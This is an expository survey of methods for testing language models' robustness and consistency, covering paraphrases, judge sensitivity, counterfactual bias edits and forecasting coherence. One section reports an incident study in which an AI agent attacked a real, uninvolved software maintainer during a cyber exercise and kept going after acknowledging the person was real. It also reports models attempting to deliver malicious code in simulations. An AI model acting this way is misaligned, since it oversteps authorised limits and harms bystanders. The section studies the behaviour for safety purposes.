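Individual answers changed more than the rankings did. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions. But a model can be consistent by always picking the first option, so consistency was not always a good sign. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, more consistent models tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79).

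How much of this is sensitivity to wording depends on whether the paraphrases were valid, and the evidence that they were is weak. The researchers observed that models gave more distinct answers as they added more paraphrases, and took this as a sign that the paraphrases kept the meaning. But adding paraphrases can never reduce the number of distinct answers, whether or not the paraphrases are valid. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which was risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage. A completed fragment may already contain an ending, possibly the wrong one.

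Memorization is another possible cause. If a model saw the original questions in training, rewording them removes an advantage it wouldn't have on new questions. The researchers found a slight tendency for more models to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which is consistent with memorization, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

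*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier report that found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, argued that much of this sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring. Many evaluations either compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options or search its text for an expected string. A new prompt can lead the model to give a correct answer in an unexpected form, which these methods then count as wrong.

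To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers both with the usual mechanical rules and with a model that compared each answer with the reference answer. The difference was clearest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the mechanical rules, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Switching to the model judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92.

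Scoring by rule was sometimes unstable, but on a mathematics benchmark, where the software could recognize equivalent expressions, it produced rankings about as stable as the model judge's. Stability depends on whether the scorer recognizes a correct answer in any form.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers saw this as support for their view, but for the other 27%, the template affected whether the answer was correct. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Random sampling can't explain this, because the researchers always used each model's most probable output. Gains on some questions must have largely canceled losses on others, since average accuracy barely changed.

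So the dispute is partly about what to measure. A stable average is reassuring to someone who wants a benchmark score, but it doesn't show whether a model will answer a particular question correctly however a user phrases it. That requires looking at individual questions, where models remain sensitive to phrasing even when people do the scoring.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the question itself changes, because Hua and colleagues reworded only the template around it. Lunardi and colleagues reworded the question and kept the template fixed. They took each model's most probable next token as its answer, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. But they used the same answer format for every wording, so a mismatch with that format would usually lower the scores on both originals and paraphrases.

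Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation due to question difficulty from variation due to prompts. It found that the effect of prompts persists in larger models and in reasoning settings and can change rankings. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all chat models were less sensitive to prompts on ARC than their base models.

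Another reply concerns the remedy. If a model judge replaces mechanical rules, the judge may itself be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges by giving each item to a judge under two instructions and repeating each instruction unchanged. They then calculated

Δ = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between identical repeats).

The subtraction keeps random variation from counting as sensitivity to wording. For example, Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded, so Δ was −0.206. Averaged over judges, Δ was −0.181 for rating coherence from 1 to 5, −0.057 for judging factual accuracy, −0.045 for choosing the better of two responses, and −0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers allowed for similarities between judges from the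 same company, only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 0.02, which they had set as the smallest effect that mattered.

This measure fails for very noisy judges because their ratings often change even when the instructions don't. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched its own coherence ratings only 67% of the time on identical instructions and 62% on reworded ones, and the small difference makes it look stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about a judge on any task where it agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

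*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem in a much smaller test. Two judging prompts led to the same majority verdict on only eight of ten questions for one model and seven of ten for another, though one of the prompts added step-by-step instructions. None of this overturns the result of Hua and colleagues. Their judge compared answers with a reference answer, which is easier than rating coherence, and its verdicts closely matched human verdicts.

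### Sampling paraphrases and searching for damaging ones

An evaluator can take paraphrases as they come, or search for ones that make the model fail. Sampling estimates how often a rewording causes an error. Searching looks for any rewording that does, so it gives much higher numbers even for the same model. If each paraphrase has an independent chance p of causing an error, the chance that at least one of k does so is

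1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 10% and k = 5, this is already 41%. The gap between a model's best and worst prompt also tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a gap of 45 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model that scored 9.38% with its worst prompt.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search for paraphrases that lead a question-answering model to give wrong answers. The small model received no reward if a judge decided that a paraphrase had changed the meaning. Otherwise, its reward was higher when the paraphrases caused wrong answers and when they differed from one another. They then tested other models on paraphrases of factual questions that those models had answered correctly. On one dataset, a single paraphrase led GPT-5 to a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five did so for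 26.0% of questions. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 41%, so the errors clustered on certain questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a much weaker model, the rates were 40.1% and 86.7%.

These rates don't estimate what ordinary users would see, because the researchers instructed the generator to use "confusing stylistic patterns", such as double negatives and archaic language. They also started only from correct answers, so they couldn't count paraphrases that corrected a wrong answer. The instructions may matter as much as the training. When DeepSeek-V3 received the same instructions without special training, its paraphrases caused errors about as often as the trained generator's in a test on Qwen2.5-7B.

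A paraphrase that leads the model to a wrong answer still proves that the model made an error, provided that the paraphrase keeps the question's meaning. Searching for such paraphrases makes this harder to ensure, because a rewrite that changes the question is also likely to change the answer, so the search tends to select paraphrases that the judge wrongly accepted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted 87% of the generator's first attempts, while people who checked a sample accepted 83%. That 4-point gap is large compared with the 6.2% error rate that single paraphrases caused in GPT-5 on the same dataset. To find out how many of those errors were real, people have to check the paraphrases that caused them rather than a random sample of all the paraphrases.

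## Counterfactual edits that change one fact

A counterfactual edit changes one chosen fact in a question and keeps everything else as fixed as possible, unlike a paraphrase, which changes only the wording. For example, an evaluator may replace "man" with "woman" in a description of a patient and compare the model's two diagnoses.

The evaluator first has to decide whether the fact affects the correct answer. If the patient has pain low in the abdomen, the likely causes depend on sex, and a model that lists the same causes for both patients has made an error. If the patient has a sprained ankle, sex shouldn't matter, and a different diagnosis is an error. When the answer should change, the evaluator needs to know the new correct answer. When it should stay the same, any change is an error, but the evaluator usually also wants to claim that the edited fact caused the change, which is hard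 to show.

### Edits that should change the answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to items from ten datasets, usually to change the correct answer. They did this because ordinary test sets often contain accidental patterns. In one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in items where the second sentence followed from the first. A model could learn to answer "doesn't follow" whenever one of these words appeared, and it would score well because the test items had the same pattern.

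A small edit can leave such a pattern in place and still change the right answer. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs that are face to face and have similar colors and poses. The experts changed "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", and "similarly" colored to "differently" colored, and each change made the sentence false. Gardner and colleagues call such a group of items a contrast set.

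They score a model by contrast consistency. The model f gets credit for a contrast set C(x) around a seed x only if

f(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x),

where y′ is the correct answer to x′. If the set contains the true sentence about the dogs and the three false ones, a model that always answers "false" is right on three items out of four but gets no credit. The score is strict for good models too. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four items right only 66% of the time, so its consistency can't be compared directly with ordinary accuracy.

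The best models of 2020 performed up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original test items. Those models are obsolete, but the experts' method is still instructive. They didn't look at model outputs while editing, because that would have fitted the tests to one model's quirks. They also wrote the edits by hand, which took about one person-week per thousand items. They thought a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. Language models can now write such edits, but someone still has to know the correct answer to each edited item.

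Some edits in a contrast set change more than one fact. The experts rewrote at least five phrases to turn a negative film review into a positive one. Such an edit is fine for scoring, which requires only that the new label be correct, but it doesn't show which phrase the model responded to.

### Did the fact change the answer, or did the wording?

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, showed that the same uncertainty affects much smaller edits. They took 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. Then they swapped every gendered word. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, which looks like gender bias.

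A baseline edit to each original question reworded part of one sentence and left gender alone. The model changed its answer on 14.1% of the questions after this edit. The difference from the gender edit is about seven questions out of 919, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Neither edit should have changed the model's answers, so it failed an invariance test both times, but these figures don't show that it was especially sensitive to gender.

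Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference, where a treatment is whatever an experimenter changes. A treatment can have several versions. For example, an evaluator can make a patient female by replacing pronouns, writing "female", or changing "John" to "Joan". The assumption of treatment variation irrelevance is that all versions have the same effect. If a model reacts to the pronouns but not to the name, the assumption fails, and "the effect of gender" doesn't refer to a single quantity.

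The assumption is doubtful for language models because an evaluator can only change a fact by changing words. Every such edit is a compound treatment because it also makes incidental changes to vocabulary and grammar. Even an evaluator who knows exactly which words changed may not know which aspect of the change affected the output.

The causal inference literature offers three remedies. An evaluator can narrow the question until only one version of the edit fits, make the change in many wordings and check that the effect is stable, or estimate the average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging. They measure how far outputs move under baseline edits and test whether the targeted edits move them further.

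### Comparing a targeted edit with a baseline edit

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make the targeted edit and count the share of tokens it changes. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.)
2. Have a language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the same original while changing about the same share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If none succeeds, use the closest attempt below the target.
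3. Run the target model on the original, the targeted edit and the baseline edit.
4. Measure how far each edit moved the output, and test whether the targeted edit moved it further on average.

In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Editing her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, so the baseline edit also changes one, replacing "a somewhat intense ache" with "a fairly intense ache".

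The baseline rewording has to change about as much text as the counterfactual edit, because longer rewordings have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. A baseline of the wrong length would make a one-word gender edit look harmless or a long edit look harmful.

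The simplest measure of movement is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. It ignores how far the model's probabilities moved. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the answer options before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)].

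JSD is 0 when the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 when P and Q have no answer in common. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip, but the JSD is about 0.021. If an edit lowers it from 52% to 48%, the answer flips, but the JSD is only about 0.001.

For each question i, with original pᵢ, targeted edit pᵢ′ and baseline edit pᵢ″, the researchers then calculate

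Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

where d is the divergence between the model's outputs on the two inputs. A paired t-test checks whether the average Δᵢ is above zero. Pairing helps because some questions are close calls on which almost any edit moves the output, and subtraction compares the two edits on the same question.

In simulations, divergence detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. But divergence requires the model's probabilities, which are unavailable for some commercial models and mean little for open-ended answers.

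### Equal flip rates can hide a one-directional effect

Neither flip rate nor JSD records which way the answers moved. Suppose an evaluator has descriptions of 1,000 male patients and asks a model whether each should see a doctor. The evaluator paraphrases every description and, separately, makes every patient female:

| Edit | "Yes" became "no" | "No" became "yes" | Flip rate | Net change in "yes" answers |
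|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 |
| Patient made female | 140 | 0 | 14% | −140 |

The flip rates are identical, but the paraphrases change patients' results in both directions, while under the gender edit 140 people lose a doctor's visit and nobody gains one. JSD could also miss this difference, since it is the same for a fall from 95% to 85% as for a rise from 85% to 95%.

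Counting the net change is enough here because every edit goes from male to female. If the evaluator also made 1,000 female patients male, 140 of them might gain a visit, and the total number of "yes" answers wouldn't change. The direction of the edit therefore has to enter the calculation. Yang and colleagues set dᵢ = +1 when an edit makes the person female and −1 when it makes the person male, and fit the regression

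yᵢ(targeted) − yᵢ(baseline) = β·dᵢ + error,

where y is a score for one answer, such as its log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer). In this simple form, β is the average shift in the score when the person becomes female, with the sign reversed for edits in the other direction. Random movements tend to cancel, and a consistent bias does not.

### Which effects remained

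The clearest use of the regression was on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, and asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession. Changing the gendered words flipped the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but the regression still showed a gender bias. β was about −0.5, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. If the model was undecided, that would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. The model was usually far more certain, so few answers flipped.

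Gourabathina and colleagues built the medical dataset MedPerturb in 2025 and concluded that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that work on two Llama models, using 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tried four edits: swapping gender words, removing them, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding emphatic language such as "really". They compared these edits with length-matched paraphrases on five measures of change, which made 120 tests in total. Most of the apparent effects disappeared. After correction for the number of tests, five results were significant, all for emphatic language on the smaller model.

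The 120 tests are not independent, because the five measures describe the same outputs. There were 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and the five significant results came from two of them. The negative results are also weaker evidence than they may seem. On one question, the larger model's divergence after a gender swap exceeded the baseline by 0.006. That isn't significant with 100 patients, but it is slightly more than the 0.005 found in the biographies, where thousands of cases made the effect clear. None of the 120 tests measured whether answers moved against women or against men, so they could have missed a bias like the one in the table above.

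The MedQA result also depends on the model. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed its answer on 7.4% of the questions after a gender swap and on 6.0% after paraphrasing. It changed its answers less often overall than the smaller model, but this time the small difference between gender swaps and paraphrasing was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

The interpretation of a counterfactual edit can depend on what the edit is compared with. In 2021, Logé and colleagues created Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, and found that GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, was more likely to deny treatment to Asian men than to other groups. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of groups and found five significant differences, three of which put Asian men at a disadvantage. For four of the five pairs, a paraphrase of similar length also had a significant effect, which Yang and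 colleagues took as a sign that the model was sensitive to wording in general.

That inference is weak, because two edits can both have significant effects that differ in size or direction. A regression would address direction, and nearly all the reported regressions found no racial effect. But they compared only Black men with white men and Asian men with white men, and neither pair was among the five with significant differences. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt the original explanation but doesn't rule it out.

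Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after paraphrasing. Making the patient a year older instead had no significant effect on four of five measures for the smaller model, and a borderline effect on the fifth.

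### Whether paraphrase is the right baseline

Yang and colleagues liken a paraphrase to a placebo because it changes the prompt's wording but should not affect the answer. They also tried two other baselines. One was to add an irrelevant sentence at the start: "A family member came with me to the appointment." The other was to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and see how much the answers varied.

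The conclusions depended on the baseline. Compared with repeated runs, 14 of the 24 MedPerturb combinations showed a significant effect, including gender swaps on two of the larger model's three questions. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with length-matched paraphrases, which test whether an edit did more than a rewording would. A researcher who wants to attribute a change to gender needs this stricter comparison. Comparison with repeated runs shows only whether an edit had any effect. That may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to use the model, since its main concern may be that some patients get different advice after a gender edit, whatever the mechanism.

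The stricter comparison can also hide real effects. Even careful paraphrases sometimes change the meaning. In a medical description, for example, "fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense". The model's outputs then change for a legitimate reason, which raises the baseline that the targeted edit has to exceed. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a negative result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline, not as proof that the fact had no effect.

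A paraphrase that changes as many tokens as a gender edit may still change different kinds of words. The gender edit mostly replaces common words such as "he", while the paraphrase may replace the adjective that describes a symptom. An evaluator could get a closer match by changing a similar fact that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's surname. The evaluator could also change gender in several ways, through pronouns, names and explicit labels. An effect that appeared in all of them would be hard to attribute to any one choice of words.

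### When one fact cannot change alone

Some facts constrain others. If an edit changes the gender of a patient with ovarian cancer to male, the new description is almost always impossible, and the model's response to it provides little evidence about gender bias. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out conditions specific to one gender. This is reasonable, but it limits the results to cases where gender was supposed to be irrelevant.

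Milder conflicts are harder to filter out. The woman who aches when she sneezes is 5 feet 3 inches tall, which is close to average for an American woman but short for a man. If the evaluator changes only "F" to "M", the patient's height also becomes more unusual for their gender. If the evaluator makes him taller as well, the description becomes more typical, but the edit now changes two facts.

The choice should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Keeping the height fixed tests whether the gender label matters for someone with exactly these measurements. Adjusting it tests whether the model treats a typical man differently from a typical woman, and the evaluator then has to attribute the effect to all the changed features together. Editing several features at once raises further problems when the neighbors come from recorded data. In either case, someone should read the edited descriptions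 and remove the impossible ones before seeing the model's answers.

### Changing a fact in an agent's situation

Evaluators can apply the same method to an agent, a model that carries out a long task by using tools, where the output is a course of action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gives an example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

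During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were simulated characters. This suggested that it attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the test. If so, information that the maintainer was real should have made it stop. In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the scenario and making that fact increasingly clear.

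Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a written summary, which the researchers could edit. They took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was a real person, for example that the account had existed long before the exercise. Others removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. The researchers made sure any combination of clarifications was consistent. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with another system simulating the responses to its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet.

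The clarifications didn't lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs where it only prepared or attempted a harmful action. Given these 25 runs, the true rate could still be as low as about 86%, but a large effect is very unlikely.

When the researchers stopped the task and asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The model had therefore not simply overlooked the new information. The edited fact changed the model's answers about attacking but not whether it attacked. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack did change its behavior. It then continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though it is troubling that an explicit prohibition failed at all. This result shows that an edit to the summary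 could affect the model's actions, so it serves the same purpose as asking "Is this patient male?" after a gender swap.

The replays used no paraphrase baseline, but one is less important here than in the medical studies. A baseline helps researchers avoid mistaking general sensitivity to rewording for the effect of a fact, and here the attack rate didn't change. Some clarifications also changed more than one fact. Besides indicating that the maintainer was real, they included information that the attack was outside the authorized targets or wouldn't help complete the exercise. If the attack rate had fallen, it would have been unclear which of these facts mattered. Since it stayed the same, probably none of them mattered much, although opposite effects could in principle have canceled out.

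Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap.

All of these replays started from one incident, so the researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. The behavior was not limited to one prompt, since Mythos 5 went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

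An evaluator can edit what the text says about a situation but can't directly change what the model believes. A note that the maintainer is real has little effect on a model that thinks the note is part of a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis for a similar reason, since it stated in 89% of the 100-scenario runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of the replays, so suspicion of a simulation probably doesn't explain its behavior. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it more often considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so its restraint may partly reflect that suspicion rather than the facts about the maintainer.

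## Entailed questions and the neighborhood of a fact

Paraphrases and counterfactual edits both alter the text of a question. An evaluator can also ask a different question whose answer must be consistent with the first answer. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, it shouldn't also give that candidate a 40% chance of not winning.

One statement entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Some entailments hold by logic alone. Most others that evaluators want to use also depend on facts about the world, which the model may have wrong.

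### Relations that hold by logic alone

Let F(A) be the probability that a model states for event A. Four relations cover most of the published tests:

- **Negation.** F(A) + F(not A) = 1.
- **Conjunction.** F(A and B) can't exceed F(A) or F(B), and it can't be less than F(A) + F(B) − 1. If rain is 80% likely and wind is 70% likely, the chance of both is between 50% and 70%.
- **Monotonicity.** If A entails B, then F(A) ≤ F(B). A candidate who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1 point, so the smaller margin must be at least as likely.
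- **Bayes' rule.** F(A | B) × F(B) = F(B | A) × F(A), where F(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. Both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen.

The evaluator doesn't have to justify these rules, but can still word a neighbor badly. The negation of "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" is "Will half or fewer of the US Senate be women in 2035?" "Will over half of the US Senate be men in 2035?" is not the negation, because the Senate could split evenly.

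### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used relations of this kind on tasks that have no answer key, including judging chess positions. The engine Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human and rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's orientation, so in a position without either, rotating or mirroring the board should leave the rating unchanged. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied several symmetries to each and recorded the largest difference in rating. This difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, 0.1 in 6.1%, and 0.5 in 0.09%.

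Failures would be far less common in normal play, because positions without pawns are rare in games between strong players. The researchers also swapped the two sides' pieces in 400,000 positions from a database of games, which should not change the rating either. Only 0.4% of those ratings moved by more than 0.05. But rare failures could be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then gave Black no chance after that move was played.

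The second task was forecasting. The table shows how often two models of that time broke a relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity questions were about quantities that can change in only one direction over time, such as the world record for the 100 meters. Random variation between runs accounted for less than 20% of the violations in the paraphrase row.

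The two models can be compared within a row, but the rows can't be compared because the size of gap that counted differed between them. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 was enough to count, while a negation pair needed a gap of 0.2. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

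In the third task, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real records. The researchers then made each record better or worse in ten ways, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. These decisions don't logically contradict each other, so the evaluator has to supply the principle that an extra crime should never help a suspect, which few people would dispute.

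### Scoring a contradiction by a guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a common unit to make the rows comparable. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and measures the arbitrage, which is the profit a trader could make by betting against them regardless of what happens.

A trader in this market can move the price of an event from F to p, earning log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it doesn't. The violation score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

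Suppose a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is then

- log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4) = log(p²/0.20) if the candidate wins, and
- log((1 − p)/0.5) + log((1 − p)/0.6) = log((1 − p)²/0.30) if the candidate doesn't.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the trader's guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. They are equal at p ≈ 0.449, where each is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues take their threshold from this case, so a set of forecasts fails a check if its score is at least 0.01.

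Now suppose the model gives 89% and 1%. Their total also misses 100% by 10 points, but the score is about 0.057, more than five times as high. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the candidate won't win, while the second forecast for that outcome is 1%. For someone insuring against the loss, this is a much bigger difference than one between 50% and 60%.

The researchers applied ten checks to a range of models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks. Models with lower violation scores also tended to forecast better, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across models, the correlation between the Brier score and the overall violation score was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49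 on questions made from news articles. For negation violations alone, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

This modestly supports using consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, but the study covered few models, and stronger models may simply do better on both. A forecaster can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything by answering 50% to every question.

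Making a model more consistent on one relation often doesn't make it more consistent on others. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the prices the trader would have set, which improved the targeted checks but didn't reliably improve other checks or accuracy. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both. Its negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

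### How coherent newer models are

A set of probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. Each of the ten checks tests one consequence of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested the whole requirement at once for a fixed set of events. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various overlapping ranges. They asked each question in a separate session.

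In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction, though the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each of the first two and a third against the last gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. This gain also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the whole set coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability.

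The average score ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

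The score also depends on what the evaluator asks. Adding events never lowers it, and it rose when questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same events and the same style of prompt.

Stronger forecasters still give logically inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and asked it forecasting questions, their negations and other logically related questions. The squared error on negation pairs was 0.047, which corresponds to the two probabilities adding up to roughly 20 points more or less than 100%.

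They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on each group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from their method, its gain fell to 2.7%. Most of the added accuracy therefore came from the reasoning rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

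Some of the inconsistency was noise, since averaging ten runs of each question removed about half of the monotonicity violations without comparing answers across questions.

Other work is more favorable to the models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of them already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) suggests one way to reconcile these results. It found that answers from separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, but stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation. A model that has learned that two probabilities must add up to 1 may be unable to apply the rule when its other answer isn't in the conversation. A test is fairer when it matches expected use, with separate conversations if different users will ask the questions and a single conversation if one user will ask them all.

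### When entailment needs another premise

Suppose a model answers that omnivores eat meat but pigs do not. These answers are consistent if the model treats pigs as herbivores, in which case its error is factual and its reasoning is correct. An evaluator will still see a contradiction if they assume the model has the fact that pigs are omnivores.

"Omnivores eat meat" entails "pigs eat meat" only with a second premise, "pigs are omnivores". Since that premise is true, a model that accepts the first statement and rejects the second must be wrong about at least one of them. But it contradicts itself only if it also accepts that pigs are omnivores. Similarly, a model that says all birds can fly and penguins can't contradicts itself only if it takes penguins to be birds.

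The evaluator can fix this by also asking about the premise. If the model answers that omnivores eat meat and that pigs are omnivores, but that pigs don't eat meat, its answers contradict each other whatever is true of pigs. *BeliefBank* (2021), an early system for tracking a model's beliefs, builds part of this into its score. It uses constraints such as "if a poodle is a dog, then a poodle is not a bird", and counts one as broken only when the model answers yes to the first half and no to the second. The constraint still relies on the evaluator's premise that no dog is a bird.

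In another example, from Wu, Jiang and Aragam's *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), "Paris is in a European country" entails "France is a European country" only if one adds that Paris is in France. They define entailment relative to everything a model takes for granted, but nobody can list all of that, so they use an invariance test, which checks whether the answer stays the same when irrelevant sentences are placed before the question. This removes the need to list the premises, but it no longer tests whether the model draws the right conclusions.

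### Consequences, prerequisites and associations

Evaluators who want to know whether a model really knows a fact often surround it with questions on the same subject. These questions can be connected to the fact in different ways. Take the fact that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine:

- **Strict consequence.** "Did the railroad begin in Maine?" The answer must be yes if the fact is true.
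- **Prerequisite.** "Is Belfast in Waldo County?" This also has to be true for the fact to be true, so in logic it is a consequence as well. The difference is that it doesn't depend on the railroad. Belfast would be in Waldo County if nobody had ever laid any track.
- **Association.** "Is Belfast on the coast of Maine?" This concerns the same city, but the railroad could have begun there whether the answer is yes or no.

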